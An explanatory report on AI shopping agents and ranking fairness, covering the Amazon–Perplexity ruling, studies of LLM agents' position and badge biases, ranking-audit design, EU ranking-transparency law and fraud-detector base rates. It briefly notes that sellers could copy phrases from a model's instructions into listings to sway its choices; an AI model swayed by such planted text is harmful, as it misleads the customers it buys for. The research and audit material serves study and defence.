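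On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge found that, under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that temporary stays kept the injunction from taking effect.

On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and opens Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court held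 that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that opens Amazon's pages from its provider's own servers.

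Even after the ruling, a shop can't check an agent that looks like an ordinary customer, but an agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse. Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents, because it is developing its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' sites.

US senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require the provider of a shopping agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the agent to act loyally towards its user. In return, platforms with more than 50 million American customers in a month would have to give registered agents access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The platforms could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost and risk. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of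 times an hour.

A platform could refuse an agent that fails its published privacy and security standards. It would have to tell the provider why and send the FTC a report, which would become public after sensitive details were removed. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem (the draft still has this figure in square brackets) and could appeal to the FTC. The FTC could overrule a refusal that was arbitrary or that the platform's information did not support.

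The draft's notice and appeal rules would give applicants much of what Harold Silver asked the New York Stock Exchange for, but the platform could keep the agent out during the 14 days, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. The rules also do not cover refusals for repeatedly facilitating fraud, so a platform that wanted to avoid explaining itself would have an incentive to allege fraud. The provider could still file a general complaint with the FTC.

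The draft would also give shopping agents more procedural protection than federal law gives Amazon's own sellers. Under the cost test, many of those sellers have a stronger claim to protection, because a seller may have most of its customers on Amazon, while an agent shut out of Amazon can still shop elsewhere for its users.

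## Testing how an AI agent ranks sellers

Once a marketplace has admitted a business, the agent's ranking largely determines how much the business sells. If the marketplace sorts offers with a formula, an engineer can look up how much a lower price helps, but there is no written formula when a shopper asks an assistant to "find a good office lamp". A tester can only show the agent many versions of the same page, with the offers changed at random, and count how often it picks each one. A company that must disclose its main ranking factors may need such a test to identify them.

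### The ACES mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), which is a good model for other testers. Its page shows eight products from real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The shop covers eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and an instruction to buy one product that would suit a typical person.

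For the main experiment, the researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave some products a badge that said "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or warned that only a few remained. They collected between 3,700 and 4,000 choices each from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

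Shuffling the products is essential because the best ones often appear at the top in a live shop, so a tester can't tell whether the agent chose a lamp for its quality or its position. ACES places poor lamps in the top row as often as good ones, so any advantage of the top row must come from position.

The researchers analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical method for choices among several options. It assigns each product j a score:

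Uⱼ = position + badges + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (rating) + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + θⱼ

The scores then give the probability of each choice:

Chance that the agent picks j = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

The position term adds one number for the top row and another for the column, and each badge adds its own number. The three β values are the weights on price, rating and reviews. θⱼ stands for everything else that makes the product attractive, such as its brand. Because the formula uses the logarithm (ln) of price, a 10% price rise has the same effect on a cheap toothpaste as on an expensive washing machine. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices.

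For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds by about 3.4 (exp(1.224)). A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so moving it to the top row raises its odds to 3.4 to 9, a chance of about 27%. The table gives the new chance after one change to a product that starts at 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
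| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Raise the price by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

### Position, price and ratings

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which column they chose most. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. According to the fitted model, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second place in the top row 27% of the time and the top left corner only 11% of the time. A seller who pays for the first position may therefore gain much less from one assistant than from another.

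The agents still showed position bias when the researchers gave them a plain text list instead of screenshots. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing the first product were 7.5 times its odds of choosing an equally good product in eighth place. The bias also remained when the researchers told the agents to ignore position.

Telling the agent that the customer was price-sensitive had much more effect. GPT-4.1's weight on price went from about −1.6 to −9.2, and the benefit of an "Overall Pick" badge almost disappeared. The people who write an agent's prompt can therefore change how heavily it weighs price, but they need another way to deal with the effect of position.

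The weight agents give to ratings makes small sellers vulnerable to hostile reviews. If a shop has 50 ratings that average 4.6 stars, two one-star reviews lower the average to 4.46, which the page displays as 4.5. By the ACES estimates, this drop would cut the shop's chance of being picked by GPT-4.1 from 10% to under 5%. A rival may therefore gain more from posting two fake reviews than from a large price cut.

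The agents also sometimes failed to choose the better product. When the products in one test were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 29% of the time. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a different one 9% of the time. In some explanations, the models dismissed a better price or rating as a display error.

### Concentrated sales and rewritten descriptions

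Allouah and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials per category in which they changed only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose some brands of stapler.

Human shoppers have different tastes, so some will still buy a stapler that most people pass over. If thousands of shoppers send the same vague request to the same assistant, one model's choices replace theirs. A business could then lose most of those sales without any change in what customers want. More detailed requests would probably spread sales more widely, but the experiment did not measure this.

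The wording of a listing mattered too. The researchers picked one product in each category at random and asked GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, to improve its description without inventing any features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

Most of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but about a quarter produced large gains. For example, a mousepad's new title put "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front and called the product "large". Its share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but by only about 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

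These gains may overstate what an ordinary seller could achieve. GPT-4.1 had the sales figures of all the competing products, which a small shop would not have, and only one seller changed its description. If all eight sellers changed theirs, much of the advantage might disappear. But a shop that keeps its old listing could lose sales to a competitor that sells the same goods and rewrites its own.

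### When the model changes

During the ACES study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the same products. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row: with identical products, it would have chosen the top row 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the new version.

Sales also shifted. The Fitbit Versa watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and different products became the most popular office lamp and toilet paper. In a live market, a seller would have lost orders without changing anything.

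A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew from about 59% to 66% by the same measure. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

### First offers in Magentic Marketplace

In ACES, the agent sees all the products at once, but in a market where agents negotiate, offers may arrive one by one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market with AI agents on both sides. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

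The agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in the most balanced case, in which GPT-4.1 hired contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Taking the first offer harms the customer only if another is better. But the study also found that customers did worse when their agents had more businesses in their search results. When the number rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

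In such a market, a restaurant with a fast computer system could beat a better restaurant that takes a few seconds longer to reply. The market's operator could prevent this by holding all offers for, say, ten seconds and passing them to the customer's agent together in random order. The agent might still favour the first offer on the list, but no business could get that place by replying faster.

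A business's position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, although both had shown a clear position bias in ACES. The tasks differed in several ways, including the number of options and whether the agent could question businesses before choosing. A company should therefore test its agent in the format its customers use.

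### Tests on later models

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) in a poster also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The overall pattern was the same as in the earlier experiments: position effects differed between models, "Sponsored" badges reduced a product's chances of being selected, and platform endorsements increased them.

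In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. A low rank made an agent less likely to inspect a listing, but the effect was smaller than for humans. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, so a test that compares only the top and bottom of a list could miss the worst position.

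The largest of these tests is more recent but mostly used older models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials in which an agent chose between two matched products. GPT-4o picked the first one 56% of the time, and about 65% when the descriptions gave it little reason to prefer either.

Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much a sentence in a listing was worth. They added the sentence to one product and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, describing headphones as a bestseller with over 10,000 customers offset a price 12.9% higher, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The warning "Only a few left in stock" offset only 1.6%, or about $2. The difference was much less visible at equal prices, where GPT-4o chose the headphones with the bestseller claim every time and those with the stock warning 95% of the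 time.

These prices varied widely between models. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the stock warning only 19% of the time. The researchers treated every claim as true, but a live agent may be unable to check a seller's claim that it has 10,000 customers. An honest shop could therefore lose sales to one that makes up a number.

The later tests suggest that position, endorsements and wording still influence AI agents. The exact percentages from 2025 are unreliable for a current model, because an update can change both the size of a bias and the favoured position.

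### How a platform could exploit position bias

If agents favour certain positions, a platform can charge sellers for those positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) studied what might happen if a platform and its sellers each learned to profit from an agent's biases. Tacit collusion usually means that competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Affonso calls this version "vertical" because the platform and the sellers do not compete with each other.

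All the results come from a computer simulation with one platform, six sellers of differing quality and a buyer that followed a fixed formula similar to the logit model above. No language model chose any products. Affonso based the size of the buyer's biases partly on the ACES results. The platform decided how far payments from sellers affected the ranking, and the sellers decided how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions. Both used a learning algorithm that tries different actions and repeats the profitable ones.

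Affonso measured buyers' benefit as the quality of what they bought minus its price, and compared it with the benefit in a market where the platform ranked by quality and the sellers did not tailor their descriptions. The benefit was 37% lower when the platform and the sellers both learned, and 27% lower when only the platform learned. It was almost 10% higher when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers could improve their descriptions most and the platform still ranked by quality.

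Much of this harm follows from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated buyer cared so much about position that whoever controlled the top places controlled most of the sales. If a real agent cares less about rank, the harm should be smaller. Affonso also describes the platform's ranking as an on-off switch, because tailored descriptions hurt buyers only when payments alone decided the order. But the simulation did not test any payment weights between 67% and 100%, so the harm might begin gradually somewhere in that range.

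In the simulation, an agent with a known preference for the top row does little damage to honest sellers if the platform shuffles similar offers, but it can shut them out if the platform sells the top row. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this problem, so an auditor should also check how the platform orders the offers it sends to the agent.

### Agents that know about the customer

The agents in ACES bought for "a typical person", but real customers may tell an assistant about their work, habits and budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether an agent given this kind of information reveals how much its customer would pay. They ran 720 conversations about wireless headphones between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent.

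In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. In the other half, it had a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers set each fictional customer's maximum budget at one of six levels between $50 and $500. Another language model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's maximum budget.

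The estimate rose by about $1 for every $1 increase in the customer's limit when the agent had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret budget. Removing details such as the customer's occupation from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it represented. Someone who asks about fine details of sound quality probably has more to spend than someone who hesitates over $40.

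The customers were fictional, and the researchers chose the limit for each description. The experiment therefore shows that one language model can recognise the type of customer another is representing, but not that it can work out a real person's limit. It also did not test whether sellers would use the estimates to charge more.

A ranking test should include several kinds of customer. An agent may choose a cheap shop for a student but never for a consultant, and a test with one generic prompt would miss the difference. If sellers set a separate price for each customer, the tester should also record the prices they offered. Otherwise the tester may blame the agent for a low ranking that was caused by the shop's higher price.

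### A small ranking audit

A company can start with a much simpler test than ACES, such as checking whether its shopping agent favours the first of two offers. The company creates two offers with the same product, price, rating and delivery time, from two invented shops called Alder and Birch. Alder appears first in half of the trials and Birch in the other half. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* uses the same kind of swap to test how 29 models choose between hotel-style listings.

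The number of trials depends on the smallest difference the company wants to detect:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here N is the total number of trials, and d is the difference between an offer's chance of selection in first place and its chance in second place. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

| Difference to detect | Share of choices, first and second place | Trials needed |
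|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 52.5% and 47.5% | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 55% and 45% | 784 |
| 20 points | 60% and 40% | 196 |

Detecting a 5-point difference therefore takes 1,568 trials in each order. If each trial costs 1p, the whole test costs about £31.

Suppose the agent chooses Alder in 60% of trials when Alder comes first and 55% when it comes second. Coming first therefore adds 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The agent also chooses Alder more often than Birch in both orders, so it seems to favor the name. Without swapping the order, the company could not have separated these two effects.

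The company should spread the trials over many products, for example by running 16 trials on each of 196 products. If it instead shows the same pair of toasters 3,136 times, it will learn little about other products. If position bias varies between products, adding products will improve the estimate more than repeating trials on the same ones.

A test should include both good and bad offers, with the results for each reported separately. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that language models tended to favour the first of two options when both were good and the second when both were poor. Averaging all the trials together could cancel out these biases and make the agent look neutral.

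A small test can find no difference even when the agent has a large bias, because with only 200 trials the margin of error is about 14 points either way. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for such tests, also warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no bias.

The company should repeat the full test before it adopts a new model or changes the prompt, the page layout or the number of offers shown. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash changed within two months under the same name, the company should also run a smaller test every month. A test of 784 trials would cost about £8 and could detect a 10-point difference. A result outside the usual range would be a reason to repeat the full test.

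If the test shows a bias, the company can shuffle the offers for each customer so that no seller always benefits. It can also run each request several times with the offers in different orders and recommend the offer that wins most often. The repeated runs cost more, but they make each customer's result depend less on luck.

### What a mock shop cannot show about live sales

A mock shop leaves out much of what happens in a real purchase. The ACES agent chose from a single page and could not open individual product pages. A live assistant might visit several shops or remember what the customer bought last year. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes tests in a more realistic web shop, where prices, ratings and persuasive messages also changed agents' choices substantially. But those tests don't show how many people would have bought what the agent chose.

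How much a ranking disadvantage reduces a shop's sales depends on how many customers let the agent decide. Suppose 10,000 people a month look for the kind of product a shop sells, and 500 of them accept whatever the agent chooses. If the agent chooses the shop 5 percentage points less often, the shop loses 25 orders a month. If 6,000 people accept the agent's choice, it loses 300, which is more than many small shops sell in a month.

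A mock shop also cannot show whether customers are satisfied. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that an agent's choice of product does not measure how much the customer benefits, and that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for people. It describes experiments with 2,012 participants in which a persuasive AI made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books. When participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, the researchers found no significant evidence that those the AI had persuaded valued their books less.

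The assistant's provider can measure how the order of offers affects real sales by randomly reordering similar offers in a small share of live requests, then recording purchases and returns. If one request in ten leads to a purchase, it would take about 31,000 requests to get 3,136 purchases. An individual shop can't run this test because it controls only its own listing.

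## Telling businesses how they are ranked

A marketplace that has tested its ranking agent knows roughly how much a better rating or faster delivery helps a seller. Sellers want this information too, to help them decide what to spend money on. EU law entitles them to some of it, under rules written before language models began choosing products.

### What a platform must disclose

Under Article 5 of the European Union's P2B Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), a marketplace, app store or booking site must set out in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. A parameter can be any general criterion, process or signal that affects the order, including a mechanism for demoting offers. If businesses can pay to improve their rank, the platform must explain how they can do so and what effect the payment has. This includes indirect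 payment, such as agreeing to use the platform's own delivery service.

The platform doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. It may also withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. But it can't use commercial sensitivity as a reason for refusing to name the main parameters. According to the preamble, it must also base its description on actual data about how much each parameter matters, so describing what the engineers intended is not enough.

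Search engines have similar duties towards websites they have no contract with. They must publish their description of how they rank websites, and anyone must be able to read it without logging in. If a search engine demotes or removes a website after someone complains about it, the owner has the right to inspect the complaint. This makes it harder for a competitor to damage a shop with a false report.

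The European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) explain how much detail is enough. They call for a "second layer" of explanation beyond a list of parameters. They are not binding, but the Commission proposes to keep them even if legislators repeal the P2B Regulation, because they also help to apply the DMA. The left column below shows descriptions that would probably fall short, and the right column gives invented improvements.

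| Too vague | Closer to what the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| "We rank offers by quality." | "Quality means your return rate, your average rating from verified buyers and your share of late deliveries. Returns count most because they are the main reason customers leave us." |
| "Search history may affect results." | "We move up brands that the customer bought in the past year. This changes the first page for about one customer in five." |
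| "Our AI finds the best offer." | "Our AI compares each offer with the customer's request. Price and delivery time have the largest effect on its choice." |
| "You can pay for more visibility." | "Paying 5% more commission usually moves an offer up two to four places." |

The Commission does not expect platforms to disclose exact weights, and it warns that too much detail can confuse sellers as badly as too little. It encourages platforms to mention factors that sellers would not expect, and to say when an obvious factor doesn't count, such as nutrition labels on a health-food site. It also suggests testing the description on a group of sellers and offering a simulator that shows how a payment would affect their rank.

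A platform has to update the description when the main parameters change, even if machine learning rather than staff changed them. Because the description is part of the terms, a marketplace must normally give sellers at least 15 days' notice of the update. It should therefore test a new language model before switching to it, so that if the model gives ratings much more weight than the old one did, sellers hear about it before their orders fall. A marketplace can't give notice of changes its supplier doesn't disclose, so it should use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one.

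### The Danish authority's four concerns

Denmark's note to the OECD lists unclear ranking parameters among four ranking practices that may harm businesses or consumers. In the Danish authority's survey of late 2024, 45% of firms selling through marketplaces were unsure, to a large or some degree, how the ranking worked, and 26% found the unpaid ranking criteria unclear. The latter figure was 19% in 2019, before the P2B Regulation applied. The two surveys covered somewhat different industries, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign that the rules have made ranking much clearer.

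Another concern is the sale of "boosts", which raise an offer's score in return for a payment or a higher commission. The authority studied hotel booking sites and found that a boost increased demand for a room four times as much as a price discount did. Expensive hotels and hotels with many existing customers were more likely to buy boosts. A new hotel with good rooms and little money may do better by paying the booking site than by lowering its prices.

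Hotels can also end up paying for boosts that help none of them. Suppose three hotels have scores of 80, 75 and 70. If the third buys a boost worth 12 points, it moves to the top with 82. If the other two then buy the same boost, the scores are 92, 87 and 82. The hotels are back in their original order, and all three are paying the site more.

An accounting program may hold invoices from many competing firms, and its provider could show each firm how its average price ranks among them. A plumber who learns that nine of ten local competitors charge more has a reason to raise prices, even though the firms have not agreed on prices. A company's purchasing agent could cause the same problem by telling each losing supplier how its confidential bid compared with the others. The company can safely explain how much price counted, but it should not reveal what competitors offered.

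The remaining concern is self-preferencing, in which a platform gives its own products an artificial advantage over other sellers' products. In 2024, 18% of the Danish firms reported that the platform ranked its own products higher, compared with 9% in 2019. The Danish note points out that a platform's own product may come first because it is the cheapest, so these answers don't prove self-preferencing.

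### When a platform ranks its own products

Article 7 of the P2B Regulation requires platforms to describe any difference between how they treat their own products and how they treat other sellers', including differences in ranking, access to data and fees. A marketplace must also give its main economic, commercial or legal reasons for the difference. Article 7 does not forbid unequal treatment, so a marketplace could comply by stating that it shows its own kettles first because it earns more from them. A rival kettle maker could use this disclosure to decide whether to sell elsewhere or complain to a competition authority.

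Article 6(5) of the DMA applies only to companies on the Commission's list. It forbids them from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. Unlike under ordinary competition law, the Commission does not have to prove that the company dominates a market or that the ranking harmed competition.

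Enforcement has still been slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Google's parent company, Alphabet, in March 2024 and reached a decision 28 months later. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search favoured several of Google's own services, including those for shopping, flights, trains and hotels. Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover; the maximum is 10%.

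Google changed its European search results in September and warned that the change had made them worse. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that all the figures behind the warning came from Google. The July decision did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Five French publisher groups have submitted evidence about those summaries to a separate EU investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

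### Google's penalties for publishers

A company can also rank other businesses unfairly when it has no competing product of its own. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse". It targets websites that publish another company's material so that the material benefits from the site's good standing in search. For example, a newspaper might host a page of discount codes run by a marketing firm. Google considers this spam that deceives users. Publishers replied that sponsored sections and commission-earning product reviews are a normal source of income, and that a penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

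In November 2025 the Commission opened a DMA investigation into whether Google was penalising publishers for earning money in ordinary, lawful ways. Google called the investigation misguided. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, before the Commission had ruled, Google announced it would stop applying manual penalties under its spam policy to searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The change took effect on 30 August. The Commission welcomed it as consistent with the DMA and said it would monitor how Google applied it, according to *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (InternetUA, 2026).

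Google still applies its site reputation penalties outside the European Economic Area, so a page of discount codes may appear in a search from Berlin but not in one from Boston. Google records the penalties in Search Console, its tool for website owners. According to *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026), a publisher can ask Google to reconsider a penalty and can now try mediation afterwards.

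Google's concession covers only penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Publishers could challenge these because each one named a site and a policy. If an algorithm gradually lowered the same pages, publishers would find it much harder to show what had happened.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, explain its approach to businesses and give them an effective way to raise problems. The proposal covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but the designation excludes Gemini, Google's separate assistant. A business that wants to rely on the requirement should check the CMA's current text.

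### Describing how a language model ranks

None of the billions of numbers in a language model is a weight on price that a marketplace could publish. The Danish note suggests that transparency rules may be unworkable for such systems, because even their owners can't follow the model's reasoning in detail.

This seems too pessimistic. Article 5 concerns how the characteristics of an offer affect its rank, and a ranking test can measure that without looking inside the model.

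Suppose a marketplace runs an assistant that chooses and buys lamps for its customers. The simplest disclosure would reproduce the assistant's instructions:

> Our assistant receives this instruction: "Choose the lamp that best suits the customer's request. Consider price, brightness, build quality, reviews and delivery time. Strongly prefer lamps that arrive within three days. Ignore the order in which the lamps appear."

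A seller who needs five days to deliver learns from the instructions that slow delivery is a problem. An auditor can also check whether the marketplace told the assistant to prefer its own brand. But the seller can't tell whether a price cut would make up for slow delivery, or how the model assesses build quality. The last sentence of the instructions may be misleading, since the agents in the ACES experiments still favoured certain positions after the researchers told them not to. The instructions alone would therefore probably not satisfy Article 5, because they don't show how the model responds to them.

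The marketplace could instead publish the results of a ranking test. These figures are invented:

> This month we tested lamps that the assistant chose 10% of the time, changing one thing about them at a time. It chose them 12% of the time when the price was 10% lower, 13% when delivery was two days faster, and 15% when the rating was 0.1 stars higher. We will repeat the test before we change the model.

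Sellers can plan much better if they know how each change would affect their orders. Suppose a seller makes £15 profit on a £40 lamp and the assistant handles 1,000 suitable requests a month. If 10% of those requests lead to an order, the seller makes £1,500. Cutting the price to £36 would bring in 20 more orders but reduce the monthly profit to £1,320 (120 × £11). Faster delivery, at an extra £2 per order, would bring in 30 more orders and raise the profit to £1,690 (130 × £13), so the seller would do better to pay for faster delivery and keep the price at £40.

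If every competitor does the same, the seller's share may return to 10% and its profit will fall to £1,300. Customers will still benefit from getting their lamps sooner, but they get no similar benefit when every hotel buys a boost.

An average from tests on lamps is a poor guide to how washing machines are ranked, and small platforms may not be able to afford tests for every category. They could test their main categories and publish the factors in order of importance, such as ratings first, then delivery, then price. That would be closer to what the guidelines require than a page of percentages, and it would not go out of date as quickly.

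The same test can reveal unintended favouritism. Suppose the marketplace puts its own brand name on half of a set of identical lamps, and the assistant chooses those more often. The marketplace arguably has to disclose this preference under Article 7, even though its instructions never mentioned the brand. A company on the DMA list would also need to correct it.

A more ambitious solution is to limit what the model decides. It can read the listings and extract facts, while ordinary code puts the lamps in order:

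> Our AI checks whether your lamp meets the customer's requirements. We do not show it your name or your position on the page, and it does not decide the order. Each suitable lamp gets up to 50 points for total price including delivery, up to 30 for ratings from verified buyers, and 20 for next-day delivery, less 5 for each extra day. You can see and correct the facts we have recorded about your lamp in your account.

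A seller who is three points behind a competitor can see that delivering one day sooner would put them ahead. If the seller's account shows "dimmable: no" for a lamp that has a dimmer, they can correct the mistake, which neither of the other disclosures would reveal.

The marketplace has to enforce this restriction technically, by showing the model only information about the declared criteria, because the model may not follow an instruction to ignore everything else. The restriction also loses some of the benefit of using a language model. If a customer wants a lamp that would look right in a Victorian study, choosing one takes a judgement that a table of facts can't supply. The marketplace could add points for style and let the model award them, but it would then have to test how the model judges style.

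Declared criteria work best for products that customers choose mostly on facts, such as light bulbs or printer paper, because sellers can check both the facts and the resulting ranking. Where taste matters more, test results are the most useful thing a marketplace can publish. In both cases, the marketplace should also publish a faithful summary of the model's instructions, which takes almost no work.

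### Vague descriptions and the risk of manipulation

Platforms often object that sellers will exploit anything they learn about ranking, while sellers complain that what platforms publish is too vague to use. The best evidence on the sellers' complaint is the European Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023), for which researchers examined the terms of 300 platforms. Only about a third of the terms contained any information on ranking parameters, and it was rather general. Very few platforms said anything about how they treated their own products, although 11% of the businesses surveyed reported different treatment in ranking.

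Businesses were less unhappy than these findings might suggest. About 10% said they received little or no information about ranking, and another 42% said a moderate amount. According to the review, this was because firms had got used to working without clear information and had nothing to compare it with. A seller who has only ever read "we rank by relevance" may not realise how much more a platform could explain.

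The review is three years old, and it noted that several large platforms had already made their terms clearer. But the Danish survey of late 2024 found no clear improvement, and only 16% of the firms surveyed knew the P2B rules well. Weak enforcement also helps to explain the vague descriptions. In August 2023, only 15 of the 27 EU countries had a public authority enforcing the Regulation.

The Commission argued in the review that platforms could explain ranking better without helping anyone to deceive consumers. It did not test this claim, which is hard to test because few platforms have published enough for anyone to exploit. The risk is real for language models in particular. In the ACES study, rewriting a product's description sometimes raised its sales sharply, although the product was the same. A seller who knows the exact wording of a model's instructions can also copy phrases from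 them into a listing, so there is good reason to publish a summary and show the full text only to auditors.

Keeping the ranking parameters secret doesn't prevent manipulation. A large seller can run its own tests on a shopping assistant or hire a consultant who has done so, while a shop with two employees usually can't. Publishing the main parameters gives the small shop some of what its bigger competitors already know.

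The risk of disclosing a ranking factor depends on what a seller has to do to exploit it. If a marketplace measures delivery times from couriers' records, a seller can only score better by delivering faster, so the marketplace can safely publish how much delivery counts. But any seller can claim to be a bestseller, whether or not it's true. If that claim raises a seller's ranking, the marketplace should check it against sales figures or hide it from the model, because dishonest sellers will eventually discover its effect even if the marketplace doesn't disclose it.

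Fraud checks need more secrecy. The guidelines ask platforms to disclose that such checks exist and how they can affect ranking, but not how they work. A marketplace can tell sellers that it gives less weight to reviews that look coordinated, and that this may lower their rating. If it added that it ignores reviews from accounts less than 30 days old, people who sell fake reviews would wait until their accounts were old enough before posting.

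## Setting the threshold for suspension and removal

Even an accurate fraud detector can be wrong about most of the sellers it flags. A marketplace that keeps the details of its fraud checks secret still asks sellers to trust that the checks are reliable.

### Why most flagged sellers can be honest

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 sellers, of whom 1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of the honest sellers.

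| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All sellers | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged sellers, about a third, are guilty. If an agent closed every flagged account, it would remove about two honest businesses for each fraudster. There are 99 honest sellers for every fraudster, so the 2% of honest sellers who are flagged outnumber the 95% of fraudsters who are. Statisticians call the share of sellers who are fraudsters, here 1%, the base rate.

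The supplier could truthfully call the detector 98% accurate, because it classifies 979,700 of the million sellers correctly. But a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. If the supplier had tested its detector on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent accounts, 98% of the flagged accounts would have been fraudulent. A company should therefore ask what share of the sellers flagged on its own marketplace are fraudulent.

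Catching more fraudsters would hardly change that share. If the detector caught all 10,000, about 34% of the flagged sellers would be guilty. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.2% of honest sellers, the share would rise to 83%.

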